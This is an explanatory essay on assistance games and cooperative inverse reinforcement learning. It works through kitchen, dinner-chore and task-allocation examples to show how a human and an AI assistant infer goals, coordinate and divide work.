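# Coordination problems in human-AI assistance: deciding and signalling who does what, and when

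## What an assistance game is

Coordination problems arise when a person and an AI assistant want the same result but hinder each other. Both may do the same job, each may wait for the other, or one may misread what the other meant. Researchers often study such cases with a formal model called the assistance game. In this game, a human and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows at the start what the reward depends on.

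Two people are in this position when they cook a meal together and only one of them knows the menu. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) models this as a small game. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes). At every step, each party prepares one unit of one ingredient, or nothing. Both get a reward of 1 if they end up with the right meal and 0 otherwise. The human may not announce the dish. That rule is artificial for a menu, since anyone would just say "soup", but it stands in for the many things people want and find hard to spell out.

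The assistant can still safely start with the meat, since both recipes need it, and if the human reaches for a tomato, they probably aren't making the sandwich. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robotics experiments with the same arrangement but 30 possible recipes. A human and a robot took turns, one action each, and the robot had to infer the meal from the human's actions.

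### The parts of the model

The definition below follows Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, with the kitchen as the example.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world; s is the current one | How many units of each ingredient are ready |
| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | The actions open to the human and to the assistant | Prepare one unit of something, or nothing |
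| T(s′ \| s, aᴴ, aᴿ) | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | The counts go up by whatever the two prepared |
| Θ | The possible reward parameters; θ is the true one | Sandwich or soup |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | The shared reward | 1 for completing the right meal, otherwise 0 |
| P₀(s, θ) | The starting probabilities of states and reward parameters | An empty counter, and each dish equally likely |
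| γ | A discount factor between 0 and 1 | How much less a later meal is worth |

The reward parameters, θ, can be anything that specifies the task. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that, for a coding assistant, θ could be a set of tests that the finished program should pass.

Both parties see the state and each other's actions, and both know P₀, so the assistant starts with some idea of which goals are likely. Only the human sees θ, which stays fixed throughout the game. In many versions the two parties move at the same time, but in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) the human moves first, and the assistant sees that move before choosing its own.

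Each party follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The human's policy, πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), depends on the state s and on θ. The assistant's policy, πᴿ(aᴿ | h), cannot depend on θ. It depends instead on the history h of states and actions so far, because an earlier action may be the best evidence about the goal. Lazarski and Fisac also let the human's policy depend on the assistant's current belief about θ. That makes sense if the human is thinking ahead, because this belief affects what the assistant will do next.

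A pair of policies earns an expected return, which Laidlaw and colleagues write as

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ].

The formula adds up the rewards from every step, with later rewards reduced by the discount factor, and averages the total over everything uncertain, meaning the starting state, the true θ, and any randomness in the two policies or the world.

With a deadline of two turns, J is easy to work out by hand. If we ignore discounting and the assistant prepares meat and then bread whatever the human does, a human who wants soup can prepare two tomatoes, and a human who wants a sandwich can prepare one unit of bread and then stop. The two players make the right meal every time, so J = 1, its maximum. The assistant never learns which dish it is making, but this doesn't lower J, because J counts meals and has no separate term for accurate beliefs.

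An assistance game is a common-payoff game, meaning that both parties receive the same payoff whatever happens. They therefore have no conflict of interest and differ only in what they know. In economists' models of employers and employees, by contrast, the employee has their own desires, which the employer must manage with incentives.

A best response is the policy that earns the highest J against a given policy of the other party. Meat-then-bread is a best response to the human just described. Now suppose that a human who wants a sandwich prepares both units of bread. Meat-then-bread then produces one unit of bread too many, and the assistant does better to prepare meat, watch what the human picks first, and add bread only after the human picks a tomato. The game and the assistant's initial information are the same in both cases, but the best response differs because the human's policy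 differs.

A pair of policies is an equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, meaning that neither party can raise J by changing only its own policy. A pair with the highest possible J is always an equilibrium, because no change can raise J further. But an equilibrium need not have the highest possible J. For example, two cooks who both do nothing are in equilibrium with J = 0, because one cook working alone can prepare only two units by the deadline, and even a sandwich takes three.

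### Updating a belief about θ

The assistant's belief, b(θ), is a probability for each possible value of θ. After each human action the assistant revises it by Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) ∝ P(aᴴ | s, θ) × old b(θ).

The sign ∝ means that the results need rescaling to add up to 1. The term P(aᴴ | s, θ) comes from a human model, which predicts how likely a person with goal θ is to take action aᴴ in state s.

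Suppose the assistant uses a crude model in which the human picks at random among the units the recipe still needs. A sandwich needs two units of bread and one of meat, so someone making a sandwich picks bread first with probability 2/3. Soup needs four units, one of them bread, so the probability is 1/4. The assistant starts at 50% for each dish and sees the human prepare bread. Multiplying each starting belief by the probability of bread gives 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 for the sandwich and 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 for soup. Dividing by their sum, 11/24, so that the beliefs add to 1, gives a belief in the sandwich of 8/11, or about 73%.

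If the assistant waits and the human takes meat next, the belief that the human is making a sandwich rises to 80%. Meat was one of two units left in the sandwich recipe (probability 1/2) and one of three left in the soup recipe (1/3). If the human had taken a tomato first, this model would have put soup at 100%, because the sandwich recipe has no tomato.

That last jump is too confident for real people, who make slips. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) allows for these by making the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's expected return and β sets how consistently the person picks good actions. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best action. Every action keeps some probability under every goal. If someone making a sandwich had a 2% chance of starting with a tomato,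 against 50% for someone making soup, seeing the tomato would leave the assistant about 96% sure of soup.

All these figures depend on the human model. A person who grabs whatever is nearest is equally likely to pick bread whichever dish they have in mind, so for that person the update from 50% to 73% was a mistake, even though the arithmetic was correct.

θ can also be a quantity on a scale. In an example from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the parties make office supplies, and θ, somewhere between 0 and 1, is the value of a paperclip, while a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items and then the assistant makes a large batch: 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3, one of each when it lies between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips above that. An assistant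 that began with every value equally likely and then sees two staples should spread its belief evenly between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. At that average 90 staples are worth 75, the mixed batch 50 and 90 paperclips 15, so it makes staples. Had the human made one of each, the average would have been 1/2, and the mixed batch would have won by 50 to 45.

### Where the model came from

In 2007 Fern, Natarajan and colleagues described an assistant that watches a person pursue a goal it cannot observe and picks actions that lower the overall cost. They had in mind applications from organising office tasks to helping people with dementia. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, by Fern and Tadepalli, named the model a hidden-goal Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of acting step by step in a world whose next state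 depends only on the current state and action. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest account of the model. The possible goals there could be all the dishes a person might cook, or all the folders a computer user might be looking for.

In the hidden-goal model, the human follows a fixed policy, which need not be a good one and which the assistant must know or estimate. Mathematically, the human is part of the environment, and their behavior depends on a goal the assistant can't observe. The assistant's whole task is to find a best response to the human's policy.

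Hadfield-Menell and colleagues started from inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward function from observed behaviour. They wanted to give an AI system the right objective and saw two obstacles to inferring a person's reward and handing it over. First, a system that learns from someone's morning routine that coffee is desirable should not pursue coffee for itself. They thought this was easy to fix by giving the system the permanent objective of maximising the human's reward and letting it learn what that reward is. The second obstacle was harder, because the methods assume that the person acts efficiently and takes no account of the observer. Someone showing a newcomer how the coffee machine works does many things that are inefficient for making coffee, such as opening the cupboard with the spare beans.

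The 2016 model, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, treats the human as a second decision-maker whose policy is chosen along with the assistant's. Because the two share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to learn, without a separate bonus for teaching or learning.

Hadfield-Menell told Filan (2021) in an interview that the 2016 model was the simplest base case of a broader class of assistance games. Real cases, he said, involve several people, rewards that change over time and much that nobody can observe. He thought of assistance games mainly as a tool for analysis. Many papers now use the two names interchangeably, and researchers are still extending the framework. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study a version in which the parties interact repeatedly, and measure the parties'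 performance by how far their total reward falls short of what the best joint policies would have earned.

### Learning a reward first and optimising it afterwards

A common alternative to assistance games splits the assistant's job between two modules. One infers what the human wants, and the other acts on that inference. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, compares the two designs, and Shah discussed the argument in an interview on the podcast TalkRL.

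In his main example, an assistant has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. An assistant that treats learning and acting as one problem can plan to make the crust now, ask Alice when she gets home, and then add the filling. The two-module design can't follow that plan because it finishes learning before it starts acting. It can either guess the filling, which will be wrong two times in three since the fillings are equally likely, or wait until Alice is back to make the crust.

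Separating learning from acting also affects which questions are worth asking. A module whose only job is to learn θ has reason to ask what time Alice likes dinner, but also what colour she would paint her house, because both answers bear on her preferences. Only a system that also predicts its own actions can tell which questions can be left until later. Separation also affects how soon the system can help. An assistant that learns while it acts can see Alice collecting ingredients for a pie and fetch the mixing bowl for that same pie, whereas a system that learns first and acts later would watch her make a whole pie and help with the next.

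Shah and colleagues also showed that reward learning is equivalent to an assistance game with a first phase only for communication and a second only for action. Because reward learning is a special case, the best plan for it can never be better than the best plan available across all assistance games. But as Shah says, the argument is about ideal agents, not how to build them, and tracking a probability for every reward function Alice might have is far beyond practical computation. Two modules can therefore be the sensible engineering choice even where a single one would be better in theory.

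The comparison concerns how a finished system behaves, not how its developers train it. Developers train many chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's answers and the model learns to give answers that score well. Shah points out that such feedback could produce a system of either design. Laidlaw and colleagues are more critical of the method as it is used, because raters can be fooled and scoring one reply at a time discourages a model from asking what the user meant. In an assistance game the return depends on the true θ, so an action doesn't increase the return just by looking helpful.

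An assistant in this model needs a belief about what the human wants that puts most of its weight on the true θ. It also needs a policy that works well alongside the one the human is actually following.

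## Why knowing the human's preferences does not settle who does what

Even if the assistant knows θ exactly, and so knows what the human wants, it can still pick the wrong job, because the right job depends on what the human is about to do.

Take a human and an assistant who are making dinner. Each has to start either chopping or washing, at the same moment and without talking first. The human is better with a knife, so things go best if the human chops and the assistant washes. The reverse works almost as well, but if both start on the same job they get nothing. Both of them know all of these rewards:

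| | Assistant chops | Assistant washes |
|---|---|---|
| Human chops | 0 | 10 |
| Human washes | 8 | 0 |

This game has two pure equilibria, meaning that neither party acts randomly. If the human chops and the assistant washes, they earn 10, and either one switching alone would reduce the reward to 0. The reverse arrangement earns only 8 but is just as stable, because both would have to switch at the same time to reach 10.

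There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both parties randomise. If the human chops with probability p, the assistant's expected payoff is 10p from washing and 8(1 − p) from chopping. These are equal at p = 4/9, and by the same calculation the human is indifferent when the assistant washes with probability 4/9. At these probabilities, neither can gain by changing alone, but they choose the same job about half the time and earn only 40/9, or about 4.4, on average.

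So the assistant should wash only if it thinks the human will chop with probability above 4/9. That threshold comes from the human's preferences, the 10 and the 8, but the assistant can't work out from them how likely this particular human is to chop. That depends on what the human expects, because the human should also chop only if they think the assistant will wash with probability above 4/9. Someone whose last assistant always chopped will probably start washing, while someone with the same preferences whose last assistant always washed will probably start chopping.

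*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls this kind of failure miscoordination, meaning that the parties have the same clear objective but can't align their behaviour to achieve it. In a small driving experiment included in the report, researchers trained one GPT-3.5 model on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Because the researchers trained the models on incompatible conventions, the failure rate is not an estimate of how often such clashes happen in practice. But each model had learned a good way to let an ambulance through, and following its own convention more skilfully would not have helped.

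### Why the better plan doesn't win automatically

Both parties can see that 10 is more than 8, which might seem to settle that the human will chop and the assistant will wash. Game theorists have argued about this kind of reasoning for decades, using a game called Hi-Lo that differs from the dinner game only in its labels and numbers. Two players each say "high" or "low", and each gets 2 if they both say high, 1 if they both say low and 0 if they differ.

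Gold and Colman (2018) explain in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that the usual assumptions of game theory give neither player a reason to say high. High is the best choice only if the other player will say it, and the other player faces the same question. If a player assumes that the other is equally likely to say high or low, high is the better bet, but the other player can work this out and will certainly say high, which contradicts the assumption.

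Yet virtually everyone who plays Hi-Lo in experiments says high. Gold and Colman explain this by team reasoning, in which a player asks "what should we do?" before asking "what is my part in it?". A designer could build an assistant that reasons this way, and it would probably do well in the dinner game because most people would reason the same way.

That solution works only if there is a single best plan. If the reverse arrangement also earned 10, asking what "we" should do would give two answers. People sometimes break such ties by choosing the option that stands out, but the same option would have to stand out to the assistant. Each party also has to trust that the other is reasoning as a team member, and a person who has just started using an assistant may not have that trust.

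A lack of trust matters more when one of the options is safe. In a version of the Stag Hunt that Gold and Colman discuss, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt the stag, but a hunter who hunts it alone gets 0. A hunter who goes for a hare gets 8 if the other hunts the stag and 7 if both go for hares. Hunting the stag together is best for both, but a hunter should try it only if the chance that the other joins in is above 7/8.

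### Resolving a coordination problem and avoiding it

Now give the assistant a safe option too. It can lay the table, which makes the total reward 6 whatever the human does. Its best choice then depends on p as follows:

| Probability p that the human chops | Assistant's best job | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Chopping | 8(1 − p), which is above 6 |
| Between 0.25 and 0.6 | Laying the table | 6 |
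| Above 0.6 | Washing | 10p, which is above 6 |

An assistant that lays the table avoids the coordination problem by choosing an action whose reward doesn't depend on how the problem is resolved. To resolve it, the two parties would have to end up following the same plan, through a signal, an agreement, a convention or one of them going first.

Avoiding the problem is often sensible, but here laying the table scores 4 less than the best plan and 2 less than the second-best. If the human is equally likely to chop or wash, an assistant that has to guess between those tasks should wash, for an average of 5. Laying the table scores 6. An assistant that could see the human's choice before acting would average 9, so a way of resolving the problem would be worth up to 3 more than avoiding it.

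Avoidance can also become permanent. While the assistant lays the table, the reward is 6 whether the human chops or washes, so the human has no reason to become more predictable. As long as p stays between 0.25 and 0.6, the assistant has no reason to switch tasks. This is an equilibrium, so the pair could repeat it every evening, even though the reward is 4 lower than it could be.

How long the two will work together therefore matters. *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (Boutilier, 1999) proposed a planning method that accounts for this. The planner tracks both the state of the world and how far the agents have got in coordinating. It can then weigh the short-term risk of a clash against the long-term benefit of having settled who does what, and decide whether to engage with a coordination problem or avoid it.

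In the dinner game, the assistant's best choice depends on how many evenings are left. Suppose the human flips a coin each evening until the jobs fit, and then sticks with the job that worked. With one evening left, the assistant should lay the table, which earns 6, because washing earns 5 on average. With two evenings left, laying the table both times earns 12. Washing on the first evening has a 50% chance of fitting, and the pair then earns 20 over the two evenings. If it doesn't fit, they earn nothing that evening, and the assistant can lay the table the next evening for 6. Washing first therefore earns 13 on average, so it is the better choice. This result depends on the human sticking with the job that worked, which is again a fact about the human's policy.

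### What the single-planner proof assumes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of policies in an assistance game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single decision-maker can't see the whole state and has to act on a belief about it. This result might seem to make coordination between the human and the AI unnecessary, because the reduced problem has only one decision-maker.

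The proof uses an imaginary coordinator that sees everything the human and the assistant both see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action. It gives the human a rule that lists one action for each possible θ, and the human, who knows the true θ, performs the matching action. Because the coordinator wrote the rule, it knows which values of θ fit the human's action. It updates its belief about θ and issues the next pair of instructions. Any pair of policies can be carried out this way, so the coordinator's best policy gives the best pair.

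In an assistance game, θ is the only private information, so the coordinator has to track only the state of the world and a belief about θ. There is always a best policy pair that depends only on these two things. This saves computation compared with problems where several partners each have their own private observations. In those problems, each partner's best action can depend on everything the others might have seen, and the time that general solution methods need grows doubly exponentially.

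The reduced problem can still be very large. In the sandwich-or-soup game, the human has four possible actions at each step and there are two dishes, so the coordinator chooses among 4² = 16 rules for the human. With 30 dishes there would be 4³⁰ rules, or more than 10¹⁸.

The coordinator can easily solve the dinner game by telling the human to chop and the assistant to wash, which earns them 10. If both arrangements were worth 10, it could pick either one arbitrarily, since one choice would set both parts. But two separate planners could each do this calculation correctly, break the tie differently and earn 0. Real partners have no coordinator to settle who does what before play begins.

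The coordinator also decides what the human's actions mean. In the sandwich-or-soup game, if the assistant has time to watch the first move, the coordinator can have the human start with bread for soup and with meat for a sandwich. This code reveals the dish at once and adds no work, because both ingredients will be needed anyway. But a person who has never heard of the code may well start a sandwich with bread, and the assistant will then be certain that they want soup. Lazarski and Fisac note that the change in the assistant's belief depends on the human's entire policy, not just on the action it observes. The coordinator knows that policy because it chose the policy itself, whereas a real assistant has to estimate it.

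Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the best policy pair as the most the two parties could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ, and they say that computing it is not the same as solving the game. In their conclusion, they call programming both parties "clearly infeasible in reality". They recognise that having several equally good policy pairs creates a coordination problem, but leave that case to future work.

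Others were slow to study this coordination problem. In 2019 Rohin Shah argued that when people talked about making progress on assistance games, they usually meant preference learning, which they typically studied in a simplified setting with a single agent learning from demonstrations or comparisons. He thought that a useful assistant would also have to coordinate with the human, and that deep reinforcement learning did not handle both problems well at once. He suggested studying coordination separately by giving the assistant the true reward, as he and his colleagues had done in experiments with the cooking game Overcooked. He was less sure that assistance games were the right approach to alignment, but the case for studying coordination doesn't depend on that, since the same problem arises in the dinner game, which involves no preference learning.

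Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have since made explicit the gap between one planner and two separate learners. They study a repeated game in which the human's preferences may change between rounds. They first solve it for a single "meta-player" who picks both policies, then for two parties who learn separately. In the second case, the human privately runs the meta-player's algorithm and follows the human policy it produces. The assistant doesn't know the policy the algorithm produces for it, and has to discover it from the rewards that follow its own actions. This works if the human changes policy rarely and the assistant adapts quickly.

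Their results also give a rough idea of how much prior agreement helps. Without it, the total shortfall in reward over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4). The growth falls to about √T if the two parties agree beforehand on a code, so that the human can announce a new policy through a string of actions instead of waiting for the assistant to find it by trial and error. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall would be 100 rounds' worth of reward with the code and 1,000 without it. They measure the shortfall against about 63% of what the best joint policies would have earned, because doing better is computationally intractable under a standard assumption. Nobody knows yet whether √T is possible without the code. Even the T^(3/4) result requires the human to follow a prescribed algorithm, which is demanding for someone doing an everyday task such as cooking dinner.

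### The best plan is often not the best advice

An assistant that can only make suggestions depends on the human in the same way. It may know the best way to do the task and still give bad advice if it ignores what the person will do with that advice.

*Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) gives an example with two choices. Going left at the start earns 0.5 and ends the task. Going right leads to a second choice, where left loses 1 and right earns 1. The best plan is to go right twice, for a total of 1. Without help, an inexperienced user goes left at the start and gets 0.5, but would choose at random if they reached the second choice.

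Now let an assistant recommend the best plan to this user, who accepts each suggestion with probability α and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. With probability 1 − α the user ignores the first suggestion and gets 0.5. With probability α they go right and reach the second choice, where the second suggestion raises their average reward from 0 to α. The overall average is

(1 − α)/2 + α².

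The advice raises the user's average above 0.5 only if α is above 1/2. At α = 0.8 the average rises to 0.74, but at α = 0.25 it falls to about 0.44, because the first suggestion leads the user to a place where they need the second one, and they may not take it. If α is below 1/2, the assistant should recommend going left. As in the dinner game, the reward stays the same, but the right action depends on a number that describes the human.

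The loss in this example is small, but losses can be much larger. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) proves that even rare departures from an algorithm's recommendations can make the result arbitrarily worse than both the algorithm acting alone and the person's existing practice. The paper also cites a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77%. Some overrides were useful because the merchants had information that the tool lacked, and overriding raised profits for products in their growth stage.

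Adjusting the advice can help. At Alibaba's warehouses, Sun and colleagues identified orders where workers would probably reject the recommended box size and changed the recommendation for those orders. Rejections fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

### Can a better human model turn coordination into prediction?

These examples suggest the objection that the assistant should learn p or α if it doesn't know them. A good enough model of the human would then turn the whole coordination problem into a prediction problem.

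For a human whose policy is fixed, I think that is right in principle, and the advice papers show how it works.

Dieckow and Murena treat the user as part of the environment by assuming that a suggestion leads to its intended result with probability α, and otherwise to whatever the user would have done. Ordinary planning methods can then find the best advice, which never leaves the user worse off than having no help. In a simulated navigation task, an assistant that had to estimate α and the user's habits as it went did about as well, for α up to 0.3, as one that knew the true values from the start. The worst errors came from greatly overestimating how often the user would accept. But these were simulated users in a toy environment, and their habits didn't change in response to the assistant.

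Real people change their habits, which makes them harder to predict. Suppose the human and the assistant both start by washing, and each assumes that the other will repeat their last choice. Both switch to chopping, then both switch back, and they clash every evening. Each assumption would be correct if the other had fixed habits, so if only one of them adapted, the clashes would end by the second evening.

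Next, suppose that the human keeps a tally of the assistant's past choices and picks the best response to it. The assistant has chopped for 20 evenings while the human washed, earning 8 each time, and now starts washing to move to the better arrangement. Chopping becomes the human's best response only once washing makes up more than 4/9 of the record, which takes 17 evenings. An assistant that tried washing for two weeks would conclude that it earns nothing. One that persisted would give up 17 × 8 = 136 and, gaining 2 per evening afterwards, would need another 68 evenings to make that back.

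A defender of the objection can fairly reply that the model simply has to include how the human learns, since an assistant that knows about the tally can work all this out beforehand. But the assistant's own policy then helps to determine p, so the assistant cannot look p up before it acts and has to choose which of the possible arrangements to steer towards. The human may also be modelling the assistant. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) point out in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that this is circular, because a learner needs a prior that allows for its partner's true beliefs about the learner, and those beliefs depend on the learner's prior.

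They also show that learning from experience can't always solve this problem. In their first example, the learner knows all the payoffs and has two actions, each of which earns 2 if the partner matches it. The partner also has a safe action that earns 1 whatever the learner does. One possible partner starts by matching the first action but switches to the safe one forever if the learner ever tries the second. Another possible partner behaves the same way with the learner's two actions swapped. The learner can't tell which partner it has before its first move, and either move would make one of them play safe forever. By choosing at random, the learner can guarantee an average of 1.5, which is the best possible.

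Few people hold permanent grudges, so Loftin and Oliehoek's main theorem concerns partners who always forgive. With a forgiving partner, the long-run average payoff from committing to an action permanently doesn't depend on what happened earlier. Even so, for every learning algorithm there is a forgiving partner against whom it does worse than some fixed action would have done. The partner behaves randomly for longer than the algorithm is likely to stick with any one action, so the algorithm gets no data on what persisting would have earned. An algorithm that eventually stops exploring also fails, because the partner can wait until it has settled on an action and then reward only one it was unlikely to choose. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees a shortfall of about 0.06 in a game with three actions and 0.32 with ten, approaching 0.5 as the number of actions grows.

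This is a worst case, in which the partner is built to defeat one particular algorithm, and for some algorithms no computer could carry out that partner's strategy. People who want dinner are not trying to defeat the assistant. The theorem rules out an assistant that learns to work with every possible adaptive partner, but not one that works with people who adapt in sensible ways. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest two ways to define "sensible" precisely. One is to assume that people adopt a complicated adaptive strategy only when they expect it to do better than a simpler one. The other is to limit how many levels deep people reason about their partner's thinking. They left to future work the design of algorithms with guarantees under either assumption.

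## Dividing the work between human and assistant

A human and an assistant can prevent many clashes by deciding who does which part of a task before they start. Researchers call this decision role allocation. In *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026) note that researchers studying how humans and computers work together first saw it as a problem of allocating tasks, but soon came to see it as one of cooperation. Allocation is still a good place to start because much of it can be calculated.

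### An example with three jobs

To divide a task well, the assistant or its designers need to know how long each party would take to do each job, how well they would do it, and when they are free. They also need to know how much effort the work requires from the human and which jobs only one party can do. They then rank the possible divisions by an objective, such as finishing early. The result assigns every job to one party, usually in a particular order.

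Suppose that jobs A, B and C take the human 2, 6 and 4 minutes, and the assistant 3, 3 and 8. Either party can do any job, the order doesn't matter, and the two work in parallel, so the task ends when the later of them finishes. There are eight possible divisions:

| Assistant does | Human works (minutes) | Assistant works (minutes) | Task ends after (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 0 | 12 |
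| A | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| A and B | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| A and C | 6 | 11 | 11 |
| B and C | 2 | 11 | 11 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 14 | 14 |

The task takes 6 minutes whether the assistant does only B or both A and B, so the two divisions are equally good if only speed matters. But the human works for 6 minutes in the first case and 4 in the second, so giving the assistant both jobs is better if we also want to spare the human effort.

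To put a number on that preference, let each minute of human work cost as much as w minutes of delay. The total cost is then

finishing time + w × minutes of human work.

This comes to 6 + 6w if the assistant takes B, 6 + 4w if it takes A and B, and 14 if it takes everything. The assistant should take A and B when w is between 0 and 2. When w is above 2, it should do everything, although the task then lasts 14 minutes instead of 6. The other divisions are never best for a positive w.

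The weight w describes what the human wants, so it is part of the reward parameters θ, and the assistant may have to infer it. The human's times of 2, 6 and 4 minutes are part of the human model. An error in either can produce the wrong division. Restrictions on who can do each task also affect the division. If only the human could do B, perhaps because it needs their signature, the fastest division would have the assistant do C and would take 8 minutes.

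The tie at 6 minutes creates a coordination problem like the one in the dinner game. If the human and the assistant follow different divisions of the work, either both do A or neither does.

### Fixed allocation by type of ability

The oldest method requires little of this arithmetic. In 1951 a report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, listed 11 abilities. Humans were better than the machines of the time at six of them: detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines were better at the other five: responding quickly and forcefully, doing routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once.

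Taken literally, Fitts's list implies that designers should give each job to the party that does it better. In the three-job example, the human is faster at A and C and the assistant at B, so following this rule produces one of the two fastest divisions. But the rule can leave one party idle. If the assistant needed 7 minutes for B, the human would be faster at every job and would do all 12 minutes of work, although giving B to the assistant would finish the task in 7 minutes.

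Critics have also called the list static and noted that it omits motivation, fatigue and the organisation in which people work. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) reply that the list is a good theory of what designers choose to automate, even if it is a poor guide to designing a particular system. They accept that machines had already overtaken people on some of the 11 points. The 1951 report warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later do, and Fitts wrote in 1962 that making the list had been "trivial and somewhat misleading".

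One experiment suggests that the list can still be useful for dividing physical work. In *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) had 26 people remove simulated damage from a surface with a tool mounted on a robot arm. Under the division based on the list, the human positioned the tool and the robot pressed it down. People did less harm to the undamaged surface and were less frustrated this way than with the roles reversed, although they took about as long. Neither arrangement was faster or more accurate than working by hand, so the main benefit of following the list was that the work became less tiring and more pleasant.

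### Recalculating during the task

A fixed division can become a bad one during the work. In the three-job example, the human does C while the assistant does B and then A. Suppose B takes the assistant 5 minutes instead of 3. The human finishes C at minute 4 and has nothing to do. If they keep to the plan, the assistant finishes B at minute 5 and A at minute 8. If the human takes over A, everything is ready at minute 6. The change finishes the work 2 minutes sooner but adds 2 minutes of human work, so it is worth making if w is below 1.

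*Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods that change roles during a task, and sorts them into rules, optimisation and learning. A rule might give lifting jobs to the robot when the human's posture becomes unsafe, or return work to a tired person once they have recovered. People can understand such rules, but a few fixed thresholds may not capture a complicated job. Optimisation searches for the division of work that best meets an objective, and some systems repeat the search after every completed job. It can weigh many factors at once, but somebody has to choose the objective, and the search may be too slow to run while people are working. Learning methods, which are less common, use the results of earlier jobs to estimate what a particular person can do.

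Some designers divide work between people and language models according to the AI's confidence. The system in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) splits a question into smaller ones and sends a human any part for which the AI's confidence in its own answer is below 0.8. Humans received 48.6% of the parts in a set of factual questions that required several lookups, but only 0.5% in a reading test based on long stories. The reading score still rose by 25 percentage points, a gain that must have come from splitting up the questions. The rule also uses only half of the information that the three-job calculation needs, because it accounts for the chance that the AI is wrong but not for whether a human is more likely to be right.

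A similar difficulty arises when an optimiser lacks data on how fast a person works. Cuellar, Hagenow and Shah (2026), in *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a planner called RAPIDDS for tasks that a person and a robot repeat many times. It minimises a weighted sum of the finishing time, a penalty for working too close together, and a term that falls as assignments become more varied. Because of this last term, the person tries different jobs in the early rounds, which may be slower but provide data on how long this person takes over each job. After every round, the planner updates its estimates of the person's speed and movements and plans again. In a study with 32 people, its plans were more efficient than non-adaptive ones and kept the robot further away, and people preferred them.

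How long a job takes can also depend on what the other party is doing. In one of the simulations in *Learning and planning for optimal synergistic human-robot coordination in manufacturing contexts* (2025), the robot took much longer to place a blue box during most of the human's tasks, but not while the human was placing a white box. With a planner that allowed for such effects, the work finished about 13% sooner on average than with a baseline. Allowing for them in the three-job example would mean replacing the assistant's single time for B with a separate time for each job the human might be doing alongside it.

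### Letting the human choose freely

Most of these methods assign jobs to both the human and the robot. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning*, Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026) instead let people pick any available job and assigned only the robot's next one. Their system multiplies several cost factors for each job, rules out any job whose product is zero, and gives the robot the job with the lowest remaining product.

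Suppose two pieces of a puzzle remain, one half a metre from the human's hand and the other a metre away. One factor in each piece's score depends on how close the piece is to the hand. Here the near piece scores 1 and the far piece 0.5, and the robot takes the far piece because its score is lower. If the human asks the robot to take the near piece, a language model (GPT-5.1) turns the request into a factor of 0.01, which lowers that piece's score to 0.01, so the robot takes it instead. But if the human is already holding the near piece, another factor is zero and the robot leaves the piece alone.

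A piece that the human wants to place gets a factor of 100. Because this isn't zero, the robot would still take the piece once it had no preferable job. A person who says "I'll do the tree" might therefore find the robot helping with the tree when it runs out of other work. To reserve the tree for the human, a designer would have to use a factor of zero.

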